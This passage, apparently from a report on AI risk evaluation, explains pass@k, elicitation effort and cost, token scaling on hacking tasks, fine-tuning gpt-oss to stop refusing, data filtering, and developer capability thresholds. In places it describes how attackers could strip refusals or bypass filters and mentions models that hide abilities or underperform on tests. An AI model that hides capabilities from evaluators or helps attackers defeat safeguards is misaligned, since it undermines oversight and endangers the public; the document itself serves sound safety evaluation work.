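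Chen and colleagues had slightly more success with a simple rule, which was to choose the output with the highest average log-probability per token. A fine-tuned version of Codex solved 37.7% of problems with one attempt, 44.5% when this rule chose among 100 attempts, and 77.5% when automatic tests chose. The rule therefore achieved about a sixth of the gain that the tests did.

A checker that makes mistakes can be nearly useless when successes are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is correct, and a checker accepts all the correct outputs but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it accepts about 100 correct ones and 999 wrong ones, so only 9% of what it accepts is correct. If one output in 100,000 is correct, the figure is 0.1%. Sampling more outputs gives the user a longer list to investigate by some better method, but doesn't change these percentages.

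Pass@1,000 may therefore realistically describe the chances of someone trying to break into a computer, who usually finds out at once whether an attempt worked. It would greatly exaggerate the chances of someone who has to test each answer in a laboratory, where a failure may not show which instruction was wrong.

### Checking each step

A checker is even more useful if it can check parts of a task. Suppose a task has ten steps, and a model has a 5% chance of getting each one right. A complete run succeeds with probability 0.05^10, or about once in 10^13 runs. But if the user can check each step and repeat it until it works, each step takes 20 attempts on average, and the whole task takes about 200 step attempts. The table shows what happens if the user can save progress only at certain points.

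| Where the user can check and save progress | Average number of attempts at a step |
|---|---|
| Only at the end | about 11 trillion |
| After the fifth step and at the end | about 6.7 million |
| After every second step | about 2,100 |
| After every step | 200 |

A single check halfway through reduces the work by a factor of more than a million. This assumes that a failed step does no lasting damage. A ruined sample or an alert network administrator could end the task, in which case the figure without a check would be closer to the truth.

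Saved progress also changes how much an evaluator can conclude from a series of failures. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a task with four milestones, where a model starts from a prepared state at each milestone and fails all ten attempts. They ask how many attempts at a milestone an attacker could make while the evaluator remains 97.5% confident that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only ten if the model keeps each milestone it has passed. The same 40 failures can therefore be fairly reassuring or almost worthless. Both figures assume that the model would do no better at a milestone in real use than it did from the prepared state, which the test doesn't check.

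Evaluators can use steps in this way to estimate success rates too low to measure with complete runs. They start the model at each milestone, measure its success rate on the next step and multiply the results. For the ten-step task, 100 attempts at each step would be enough for a rough estimate of a rate near 10^−13. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used a similar shortcut to predict how its system would do over a million steps of a harmless disk-moving puzzle. It measured the success rate on a random sample of steps, with all earlier steps already done correctly. The error rate per step hardly changed as the puzzle grew, which made the prediction easier. In a hazardous task, one step may be much harder than the rest, and a random sample could easily miss it.

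*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested this milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues had proposed for rare dangerous abilities. It used ten harmless tasks that the models could sometimes complete, so the estimates could be compared with true success rates. When a run counted as a success only if the model passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell outside the 97.5% confidence interval on only one task. When any run with the right final answer counted, the true rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks. On one task the estimate was 56% and the true rate was 91%.

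The estimates were too low because the models often reached the right answer by another route. The researchers deliberately chose tasks whose steps depend on each other, so the error may be larger for open-ended tasks. An estimate that counts only the expected route is particularly risky for hazardous tasks, because an attacker can use any route that works.

### Counting an expert's help

If a model never gets past a milestone, there is no success rate to multiply. For these cases, Phuong and colleagues proposed that an expert should help the model and that evaluators should measure how much help it needs. As Højmark and colleagues describe the method, the model writes N possible outputs at each step, and software sorts them from most to least probable. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one that seems likely to make progress. Picking the output at position i counts as

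log2(i(i + 1)) bits

of help. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The first output on the list costs 1 bit, the second 2.6 and the third 3.6. An expert who picks the first output, then the third, then the second has given about 7.2 bits in total. Each bit halves the estimated probability that the model would have succeeded without help, so the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

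The formula comes from treating 1/(i(i + 1)) as the probability that the useful output is at position i. These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list, and they fall slowly enough to leave some chance that the useful output is far down the list. But they don't depend on how good the model's outputs are.

This caused serious errors when Højmark and colleagues tried the method with 16 outputs per step. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the true success rates. In the easiest task, the model had to submit the number 1 and then keep doubling it. The model succeeded in 96% of runs, but the expert method estimated 0.4%. The formula gives this figure if the expert accepts the first output eight times in a row, because it counts 1 bit even for an output that needs no help. For the hardest task, the estimate was 0.8% and the true rate was 3%, so the method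 ranked that task as easier than the easiest one.

No conversion table could fix this, because two tasks can have the same score and very different success rates. An evaluator could add trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing a greeting at the end, until it required as many bits as a difficult one. Højmark and colleagues argue that an accurate method would have to weight each choice by how likely the model was to make it unaided. If nearly every output would make progress, the expert's choice should add almost nothing to the score.

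Even with better weights, readers could interpret the result as either an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone or a description of how much guidance a person would have to supply. The second interpretation may be more useful for assessing misuse by experts, because an expert can recognise a promising output at every step, much like the checker in the ten-step example.

### Does a large k reward guessing?

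Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A machine that picked one of these numbers at random would have about a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, but it would seem absurd to conclude from such a success that the machine can do the mathematics.

This objection matters in a dispute about what reinforcement learning does to a model. In one common form, the model attempts problems, a program checks its final answers, and training reinforces the kinds of output that led to right answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models trained this way with their base models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook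 them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training helped models find solutions more often but added no new solutions, and that it reduced the range of problems the models could solve. But training a model on a stronger model's outputs did seem to add abilities.

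The comparison would show very little if the base models were merely guessing more widely, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The base model had solved 25 such problems in a school-level set, and on 24 of them at least one attempt had reached the answer by valid reasoning. The same was true of five out of six AIME problems, not counting one unclear case. The results also held for programming, where a random guess has almost no chance of passing all the tests. Guessing therefore doesn't seem to explain the main result, although six AIME problems is a very small sample.

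*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that one kind of reinforcement learning can add an ability. This may be compatible with the findings of Yue and colleagues, who tested particular training methods on particular models and so can't show that no reinforcement learning could do this. Part of the disagreement is also about what counts as adding an ability. If training raises a model's success rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 3, the ability is new when measured by pass@10, but not when measured by pass@100,000. Yue and colleagues defend the values of k they used, such as 128 and 1,024, as within practical reach.

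Which model is more dangerous also depends on k. Someone with one attempt would probably do better with the trained model, but someone who can make a thousand attempts and check them automatically may do better with the base model. A developer that measures only pass@1 could therefore miss the greater risk, particularly if it also publishes the base model's weights.

Other measures give less credit for guessing. One counts an attempt as a success only if its reasoning is valid, as in the hand check, but this takes a lot of work, and the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer. Another requires several successes in a row. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran AI agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks and reported both pass@k and the probability that all k attempts succeed. The random AIME machine would get three right answers in a row only once in a billion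 tries, so it would score close to zero on this measure. But a model that breaks into a network one time in ten would also score very low.

For hazardous tasks, it is better to compare the model with random guessing. If a four-digit code protects something dangerous, a program that tries random codes will need 10,000 attempts on average to find it. That program can do real harm, but it was always available, so a language model that also needs 10,000 attempts adds no risk. A model that needs only 100 attempts reduces the work by a factor of 100, and that reduction is the model's contribution to the risk.

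### Choosing k

The right k is the number of attempts that the relevant person can make and check. Someone who can generate a million outputs but test only 20 of them has a k of 20, or slightly higher if they can pick out the most promising outputs to test. The table shows how much this matters for a model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000.

| What limits the person | k | Chance of at least one success |
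|---|---|---|
| A failure would give them away | 1 | 0.1% |
| They can run 20 laboratory trials | 20 | 2% |
| They have an automatic test and can pay for 1,000 attempts | 1,000 | 63% |
| They have an automatic test and can pay for 10,000 attempts | 10,000 | over 99.99% |

Whether k should count one person's attempts or everyone's depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model should count the attempts of everyone who might misuse it, since the harm is the same whichever of them succeeds. But it should include only attempts by people who could recognise a success. If users learn from their failures, p will rise from one attempt to the next, and the basic formula will underestimate their chance of success.

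Once k is fixed, the evaluator can choose the highest acceptable chance of a success, q, and work backwards to the highest acceptable success rate:

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(1/k)

When q is small, this is roughly q/k. For k = 1,000 and q = 10%, the limit on p is about 1 in 9,500. To be 95% confident that a model's p is below that limit, the evaluator would need about 28,400 attempts without a success. In general, the test needs about 28 times as many attempts as it is meant to cover when q is 10%, and about 300 times as many when q is 1%.

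Few evaluators can run enough attempts to test this directly on long tasks. If k is 20, a direct test takes about 570 attempts, which may be practical. If k is 100,000, it takes 2.8 million, so the evaluator will have to rely on a forecast or on success rates for separate steps, and on the assumptions behind them.

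## How much effort may go into making the model succeed?

A person who can afford 10,000 attempts at a task could instead spend some of the money on a better prompt or better software, and then perhaps need only a hundred attempts. Evaluators call this work elicitation, because it aims to bring out a model's best performance. Elicitation effort is the money, time, skill and computation that go into it.

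Improving the prompt usually takes the least effort. Next come allowing more attempts or more tokens per attempt, then writing tools and scaffolds, and finally further training, which changes the model's weights. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used published results to estimate how much computing power techniques like these require. The table gives one example of each form of effort.

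| Form of effort | Example | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Running cost, compared with plain use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Ask the model to reason step by step | None | About 10 times |
| More attempts | Generate 100 answers and let a trained checker choose | About 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Scaffolds | Let copies of the model divide up a task and learn from mistakes | None | About 80 times |
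| Further training | Teach the model to use a calculator and a search engine | About 0.1% | No change |

These figures leave out human labour, which is often the main cost of a scaffold. They also show that the ranking of methods by cost can change with how much the model is used, because training costs the most at the start but may add nothing to the cost of later runs, while a checker makes every answer more expensive.

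### The effort account

Pass@k takes the success rate as given and depends on how many attempts a person can make. The effort account allows the person to raise the success rate as well. On this account, a model can easily do a task if someone can get it to succeed at a stated rate for less than a stated budget. If S(E) is the highest chance of success that anyone could buy with a total spending of E, the task is easy when

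S(B) ≥ r

where B is the budget and r is the rate.

For someone who needs only one success and can recognise it, the average cost is

F + c/p

Here F is the fixed cost of elicitation, c is the cost of making and checking one attempt, and p is the success rate after elicitation. The formula divides by p because a first success takes 1/p attempts on average. If N is that average, the person makes one attempt and, with probability 1 − p, fails and still needs N more on average. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

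The table applies the formula to three invented set-ups for the same task.

| Set-up | F | c | p | One success | 100 successes | One success, if each check costs another $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | $0 | $10 | 0.1% | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $5,010,000 |
| Better scaffold | $2,000 | $20 | 2% | $3,000 | $102,000 | $253,000 |
| Further training | $50,000 | $20 | 40% | $50,050 | $55,000 | $62,550 |

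The scaffold is the cheapest way to get one success, but training is cheaper for getting more than about 50. Training is also the cheapest way to get a single success when each check is expensive, as a laboratory trial would be. People who can't check answers cheaply therefore gain the most from a more reliable model.

Spending the average cost of a success doesn't guarantee one. With the scaffold, $3,000 pays for 50 attempts and gives a 64% chance of success. A 95% chance takes 149 attempts, or $4,980 in total. Spending the same $3,000 on ordinary prompts would give a 26% chance.

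F is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate, because it includes everything the person tried that didn't work. A novice with $50,000 may still not know how to train a model, so a budget should include the person's skills and time as well as money.

### Early estimates

Davidson and colleagues measured the benefit of elicitation by how much extra training computation would improve the model equally. If a model trained with computation C does as well with some enhancement as a plain model trained with C′, the enhancement has a compute-equivalent gain of C′/C. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some of more than 20, although the one-time cost was typically under 1% of the cost of the original training. The computation for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million at the time, so an enhancement at 0.1% of that would have cost $50,000. The gains apply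 to particular benchmarks, and because the data came from other researchers' papers, Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate.

METR (2024) measured the effect directly on 195 fairly easy tasks, including programming, fixing servers and answering questions. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of them after its initial training and 30% after OpenAI's further training. METR then added tools, changed the prompts and trained a second model to choose among eight possible actions at every step. These changes raised the score to 38%, an increase small enough to be chance. Some of the increase from 5% to 30% may be due to limited work on prompts for the initial model, on which METR spent only a day or two.

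More elaborate software doesn't always help: two publicly available scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model. But a scaffold that suits the task can help a great deal. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of software flaws of one kind. With a scaffold that other researchers designed for the purpose, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts.

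### Longer runs

METR gave each GPT-4 agent 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point its success rate had stopped rising. Such plateaus were common at the time. Models lost track of what they were doing or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly raised the cost without improving the results.

That changed for hacking tasks with models released from about November 2025. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI reported with the security company Irregular that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than evaluators typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The average run at the higher limit cost about $10, and none cost more than $60.

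McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, extended the comparison to other subjects. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with five runs per task. To plot success against tokens, they counted each run as a failure until the model first gave a correct answer, and as a success from then on. A single set of long runs therefore gives a result for every smaller budget. The table shows how much the average score rose when they raised the token budget above the one that published tests typically use.

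| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

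Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain HealthBench, where 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a lot between models. On AISI's 71 hacking exercises, all ten models it tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Some of these gains depend on having a way to check answers. In half of the runs on the five benchmarks in the table, the model was told after each answer whether it was right, and could try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. Even without feedback, a model could give up to 999 answers, and McFadyen and colleagues counted the run as a success if any of them was correct. A user who had to pick one of those answers would often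 do worse. When the researchers scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The curves are therefore a better guide to hacking, where a user can see that an attack has worked, than to advice that the user can't check.

On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token limit raises the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If that trend continued, reaching 55% would take 1.25 billion tokens, or around $250 a run if cost rose in proportion. An evaluation with many tasks and several runs of each would be expensive at that price, but $250 would be a small sum for most attackers.

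AISI and Irregular also report cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This estimates c/p, without the fixed cost F. Cost per success typically falls as the token limit rises, because more runs succeed, and then rises again as the model spends tokens on runs that have already gone wrong. The most economical limit for that set of tasks is the one with the lowest cost per success.

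The average cost of a success can also mislead. In AISI's example, if a run costs $10 at the higher limit and 40 cents at the lower one, a success costs about $33 with long runs and $8 with short ones. But the short runs may be succeeding only on the easy tasks, in which case an attacker could not complete a hard task by running more of them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones, the 20-hour simulated network attack, until it had at least 30 million tokens.

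AISI found a regular relationship between the length of a task and the tokens it needs, based on the successful run that used the fewest tokens for each of 289 software and hacking tasks. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and these failures can't be distinguished from inability. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million increased the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI noted in May that the longest task in the suite takes about 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. The higher limit also made the estimated trend in progress across the past year's models about 60% steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

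### Training a model to do its worst

Further training matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then change them. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable adversary could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversary who has technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained the larger version of gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained one copy to be as good as possible at biology and another at hacking.

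The biology scores rose substantially. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained model beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The researchers attribute most of the gains to the model no longer refusing and having learned to use a web browser better.

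Hacking scores barely changed. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and the browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Three other methods, including training on successful examples from a stronger model, each added at most four points. In five simulated networks, no version succeeded without hints. The researchers fitted a curve to the results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of a set of professional-level exercises. They thought this might be practical for an attacker working offline, but would probably deter one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

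Overall, the retrained models did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level for both hazards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss hadn't reached that level either.

This is much stronger evidence than the refusal counts that developers of open models had mostly reported. But OpenAI was assessing its own product, and its effort was uneven. It used some of the best training methods available, but it had only 264 hacking exercises to train on and gave the model fairly basic tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that better scaffolds or more data might have raised the scores, and spending a million dollars on computing would not rule that out.

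O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, measured how much training it takes to teach a model knowledge that its developers tried to keep from it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, after removing documents that might contain knowledge useful for biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9% of the documents. They then trained the models on the kind of text they had removed, as an attacker might. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps.

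These numbers measure effort directly. A filter that makes an attacker do ten times as much training raises F, even if the attacker could still eventually succeed. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which O'Brien and colleagues trained each model. Their models were also small, and they measured the knowledge with multiple-choice questions, of which even the unfiltered model answered only about half correctly. It is unclear how the result would carry over to a much larger model.

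The filter could also be bypassed with less effort, because the models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, for instance after a web search. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with this kind of help. Evaluators therefore need to test a safeguard against each form of effort, both separately and in combination.

### What a failure proves

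If an evaluator spends E on elicitation and the model fails, S(E) may still be high, because S(E) is what the best use of the money would achieve and the evaluator has tried only a few uses. Every measured curve of success against spending therefore lies on or below the true one, apart from statistical error.

A plateau in performance doesn't show that a model has reached its limit either. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the set-up may cause the plateau, for example through a time limit or poor handling of a long run's history. GPT-4 Turbo would have stayed near 5% on the security benchmark however long its evaluators ran the original scaffold. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that evaluations can never establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation has been good enough.

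But Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluator worried about misuse only has to be better than the attackers at finding what a model can do, though they think current evaluations fall well short of this. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* develops the same idea. The evaluator assembles a team to stand in for the likely attackers. If the team is larger and more skilled than the attackers and still can't make the model succeed, that is good evidence that the attackers would fail too. The post gives the example of a hundred full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

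This replaces an unanswerable question about the model with a comparison between evaluators and attackers. It works well when the attackers are amateurs but badly when they are governments, because governments keep their abilities secret. It is also less secure than a simple comparison of budgets suggests, because attackers don't all try the same thing. Ten evaluators working for a month put in about 200 working days. A thousand users who each spend two days put in 2,000, and if just one of them finds and publishes a working method, the others can use it without repeating the work.

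The argument also assumes that the model isn't hiding abilities. Detecting them requires different methods, and a model acting on its own might use an ability that no human team had managed to bring out.

### When to stop

An evaluator who can't prove that no better method exists still has to stop somewhere. METR (2024) published guidelines for deciding when, based on the causes of the remaining failures. It sorts them into three kinds:

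- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix that may do harm elsewhere. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that never checks will make more mistakes.

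The evaluator works on a set of practice tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have seriously tried to fix the main causes of other failures. If new problems keep appearing, it is enough to address the five most important causes. The evaluator then gives the model a separate test. If a spurious failure occurs in that test, the evaluator can either fix it and run the task again or count it as a success, which is deliberately pessimistic.

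At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to try to improve it. METR describes the procedure as informed guesswork because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

In an accompanying protocol, METR suggests about a month of work at a cost of less than $2 million. If a developer's own team can't improve a model's performance much in that time, METR considers this "moderately good evidence" that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. METR notes that this could be wrong if the team missed a simple trick, or if general progress later makes the work much easier.

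METR chose these limits largely for the developer's convenience. A month seemed a reasonable delay, and ten such evaluations a year would cost a small company $20 million. Neither consideration reflects what an attacker could spend. It would be better to decide which attackers matter, estimate their budget B, and then spend more than B on evaluating the worst hazards. If the model succeeds early, the evaluator can stop, because the task has turned out to be easy.

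The protocol also proposes a spending limit for each attempt of at least twice the cost of paying a person to do the task. At $100 an hour, a 20-hour network attack would cost $2,000 in labour, so the limit would be at least $4,000. AISI's runs of up to 50 million tokens cost $10 on average. In 2024, METR saw little reason to go higher because agents made poor use of extra tokens. Agents now use them well, and the rule would allow far larger budgets than evaluators usually pay for.

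AISI is working on a different stopping rule based on a "minimum informative budget", the point at which more computation no longer lets the model complete harder tasks. To check whether a score is still rising, McFadyen and colleagues take the gain from the last doubling of the budget and convert it to a rate per tenfold increase. They call growth weak if that rate is below one percentage point. If a score rises from 40% to 43% in the last doubling, the rate is 3/0.301, or about 10 points, so the test has stopped too soon. This rule keeps an evaluator from mistaking the effect of a small budget for inability, but it can't show whether a different scaffold would have done better.

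### Leaving a margin

The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance an evaluator measures and the performance people could get from the model with more effort. Because the gap is never zero, METR recommends a safety margin. The evaluator estimates how much further work would raise the score, adds that to the measured score, and compares the total with the limit.

With GPT-4, for instance, the agent scored 30% before METR's improvements. That is under a limit of 35%, but adding a margin of 8 points, the amount METR later gained, would have put it over. On the security benchmark, however, one new scaffold raised the score by 66 points, so a margin of 8 would not have been enough. A margin measured on one kind of task, with one generation of models, may be far too small for another. METR's tasks were also harmless and mostly easy, and METR thought developers might have left more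 room for improvement on hazardous tasks, which they don't usually train models to do.

METR also proposed a very cautious rule, under which a model with a time horizon below one hour was considered unlikely to cause serious harm, even after further elicitation and up to four times as much training. This margin was usable in early 2024, when models were far from dangerous. METR calculated that time horizon differently from its later ones, but models now manage tasks of many hours, so hardly any leading model would pass.

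### Does training reveal an ability or create one?

With enough training, a model can learn almost anything. Someone with the right data and several hundred million dollars could start from random weights and end up with a leading model. If all of that training counted as elicitation, we would have to credit the random weights with every ability of the finished model, and the evaluator would learn nothing about the original model.

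The effort account avoids the absurd conclusion that random weights make hazardous tasks easy, because getting a success from them would take far more effort than the budget allows. But a milder form of the objection still applies within the budget. Redwood Research points out that even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, could probably learn to behave harmfully whenever a particular date appeared in its prompt. If an evaluator trains a model on exactly the task in the test, a high score may show only that the task is easy to teach.

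One remedy is to keep the training tasks different from the test tasks, as OpenAI did when it trained on easier hacking exercises and tested on professional ones. If training on one kind of problem also improves performance on very different problems, it has probably drawn on something the model already had. Redwood Research notes a drawback, which is that a model that underperforms only on the test tasks may continue to do so. The amount of training needed is another clue, as it was with the password-locked models. A 2023 study by Jain and colleagues, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, concluded that later training usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them intact, so a little more training brings them back. The filtered models, by contrast, resist a great deal of training, as one would expect if they had never had the knowledge.

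The evaluator can also give the same training to a weaker model as a control. If both models reach the same score, the ability came mainly from the training data, but if only the stronger one improves, its gain came mostly from what it could already do.

In many cases it will remain unclear whether training revealed an ability or created it, but evaluators can often judge safety without knowing. An attacker gets the same result either way. The judgment depends on how much money the model saves the attacker, which is the cost of a success starting from the best alternative minus the cost starting from this model. If this model needs $50,000 of training to produce a working result, and a freely available model needs $60,000 to reach the same success rate at the same cost per attempt, this model saves the attacker $10,000.

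Wallace and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. They didn't retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what those models can do and overestimated what gpt-oss added. They also warn against relying on the comparison alone, because a series of releases that each add a little could together lead to a very dangerous model.

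### Tomorrow's tools

A measurement of effort goes out of date even if the model's weights never change. Better scaffolds reduce F and tokens get cheaper, so an attack that costs too much this year may be affordable next year. One could object that measuring today's cost is therefore pointless.

The objection is a good reason to put a date on every result and to work out how long it will last. If the cost of a success halves every h months, and an evaluator has shown that it is now at least E, it will stay above an attacker's budget B for about

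h × log₂(E/B) months

Suppose evaluators spend $1 million without getting the model to succeed, each attacker has $100,000, and costs halve every six months. The result should hold for about 20 months, or about ten if costs halve every three months. This estimate assumes that the evaluators used the best available methods and that costs fall smoothly. A new scaffold like the one in the security benchmark could make the result obsolete in a day, so evaluators should also repeat the test whenever a major new method appears.

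Repeating the test helps only if the developer can still act on the results. As long as the weights are secure, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if a new test gives a bad result. Redwood Research argues that an evaluator can therefore treat each period between tests separately, using the tools that exist at the time. If the weights are released, the evaluator would instead have to match the efforts of everyone who will ever work on the model, including those using methods that nobody has invented yet. Redwood Research doubts that any team could do that.

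The two kinds of release also allow different forms of effort. People who use a model through an interface can write prompts, make many attempts and build scaffolds, and some developers sell them limited further training, but the developer may notice what they are doing. Evaluators can have advantages these users lack, such as a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Anyone who has the weights, including someone who stole them, can do whatever the evaluators did without being watched. Barnett and Thiergart therefore regard security against theft as a condition for trusting any test that relies on the evaluators' special access.

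For a model behind an interface, the evaluator can reasonably assume a budget for prompts, attempts and scaffolds over the months until the next test, plus an allowance for theft of the weights. For released weights, the budget has to include further training and cover a much longer period, perhaps until better models are so widely available that this one makes no difference to an attacker. A developer that keeps control of the weights can correct an underestimate later, but one that releases them cannot recall downloaded copies, so it needs a wide enough margin from the start.

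## What do developers and governments count as a dangerous capability?

Whether a task that costs $50,000 counts as easy depends on where someone sets the limit. AI developers have set most of the current limits, in policies that specify which safeguards a model needs once it reaches each capability threshold. Almost none of these thresholds include a success rate or a number of attempts. Most describe in words what a model can do or help someone do, so the developer has to judge whether the test results fit the description.

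### Anthropic's thresholds

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. Footnotes add that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that the comparison could be with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023.

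Both thresholds fit the effort account because they describe the skills and money of the people involved, but they don't specify how often the team must succeed, whether nine times in ten or once in fifty. Because the baseline is fixed at 2023, a new model could reach CB-2 even if it gave an attacker no advantage over a model that is already freely available. Without a fixed baseline, the threshold would get harder to reach every time a competitor released a better model.

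Another threshold covers sabotage by AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily and gives wide access. It applies when these systems could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely "if directed toward this goal". This definition is close to the conditional account, so a model can reach the threshold without having shown any tendency to sabotage.

Only the threshold for automated research and development includes numbers. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also reaches it if the pace of AI progress doubles, so that two years of progress take one, or if Anthropic expects this to happen, for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is a factor of 9, so a year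 at double the pace would bring a factor of 81.

### OpenAI's levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, for each hazard it tracks. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical model could open up new pathways. Both need safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

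For hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify how many attempts the model may make. One success per system is presumably enough, since a working attack is easy to recognise and often reusable. If so, this is a pass@k threshold with k unspecified.

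OpenAI is more specific about elicitation and says its evaluators should try to match what the expected attackers could get out of the model. They should use the strongest settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, they should also train the model further.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects that the High threshold requires a model to automate hacking, because a model might make human hackers far more effective before it could automate their work. CB-2 has a similar weakness. A model that let one specialist do the work of ten would be very dangerous, but it might not meet the threshold because a team would still have to recruit that specialist.

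The table shows which account of "easily" each of these thresholds most resembles.

| Threshold | Who has to succeed | Numbers in the definition | Closest account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical training | None | Effort, with a small budget |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars | No success rate | Effort, with a large budget |
| Anthropic, sabotage | The model | None | Success when the model tries |
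| Anthropic, automated research | The model, in place of the research staff | At most five times the cost, or twice the pace of progress | Effort |
| OpenAI, Critical hacking | The model, without human help | None | One success in k attempts |

### What governments require

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines its misuse thresholds by the additional expected harm that a model's help would cause. Expected harm is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it is, so even a rare success could put a model over the threshold if the consequences were severe enough.

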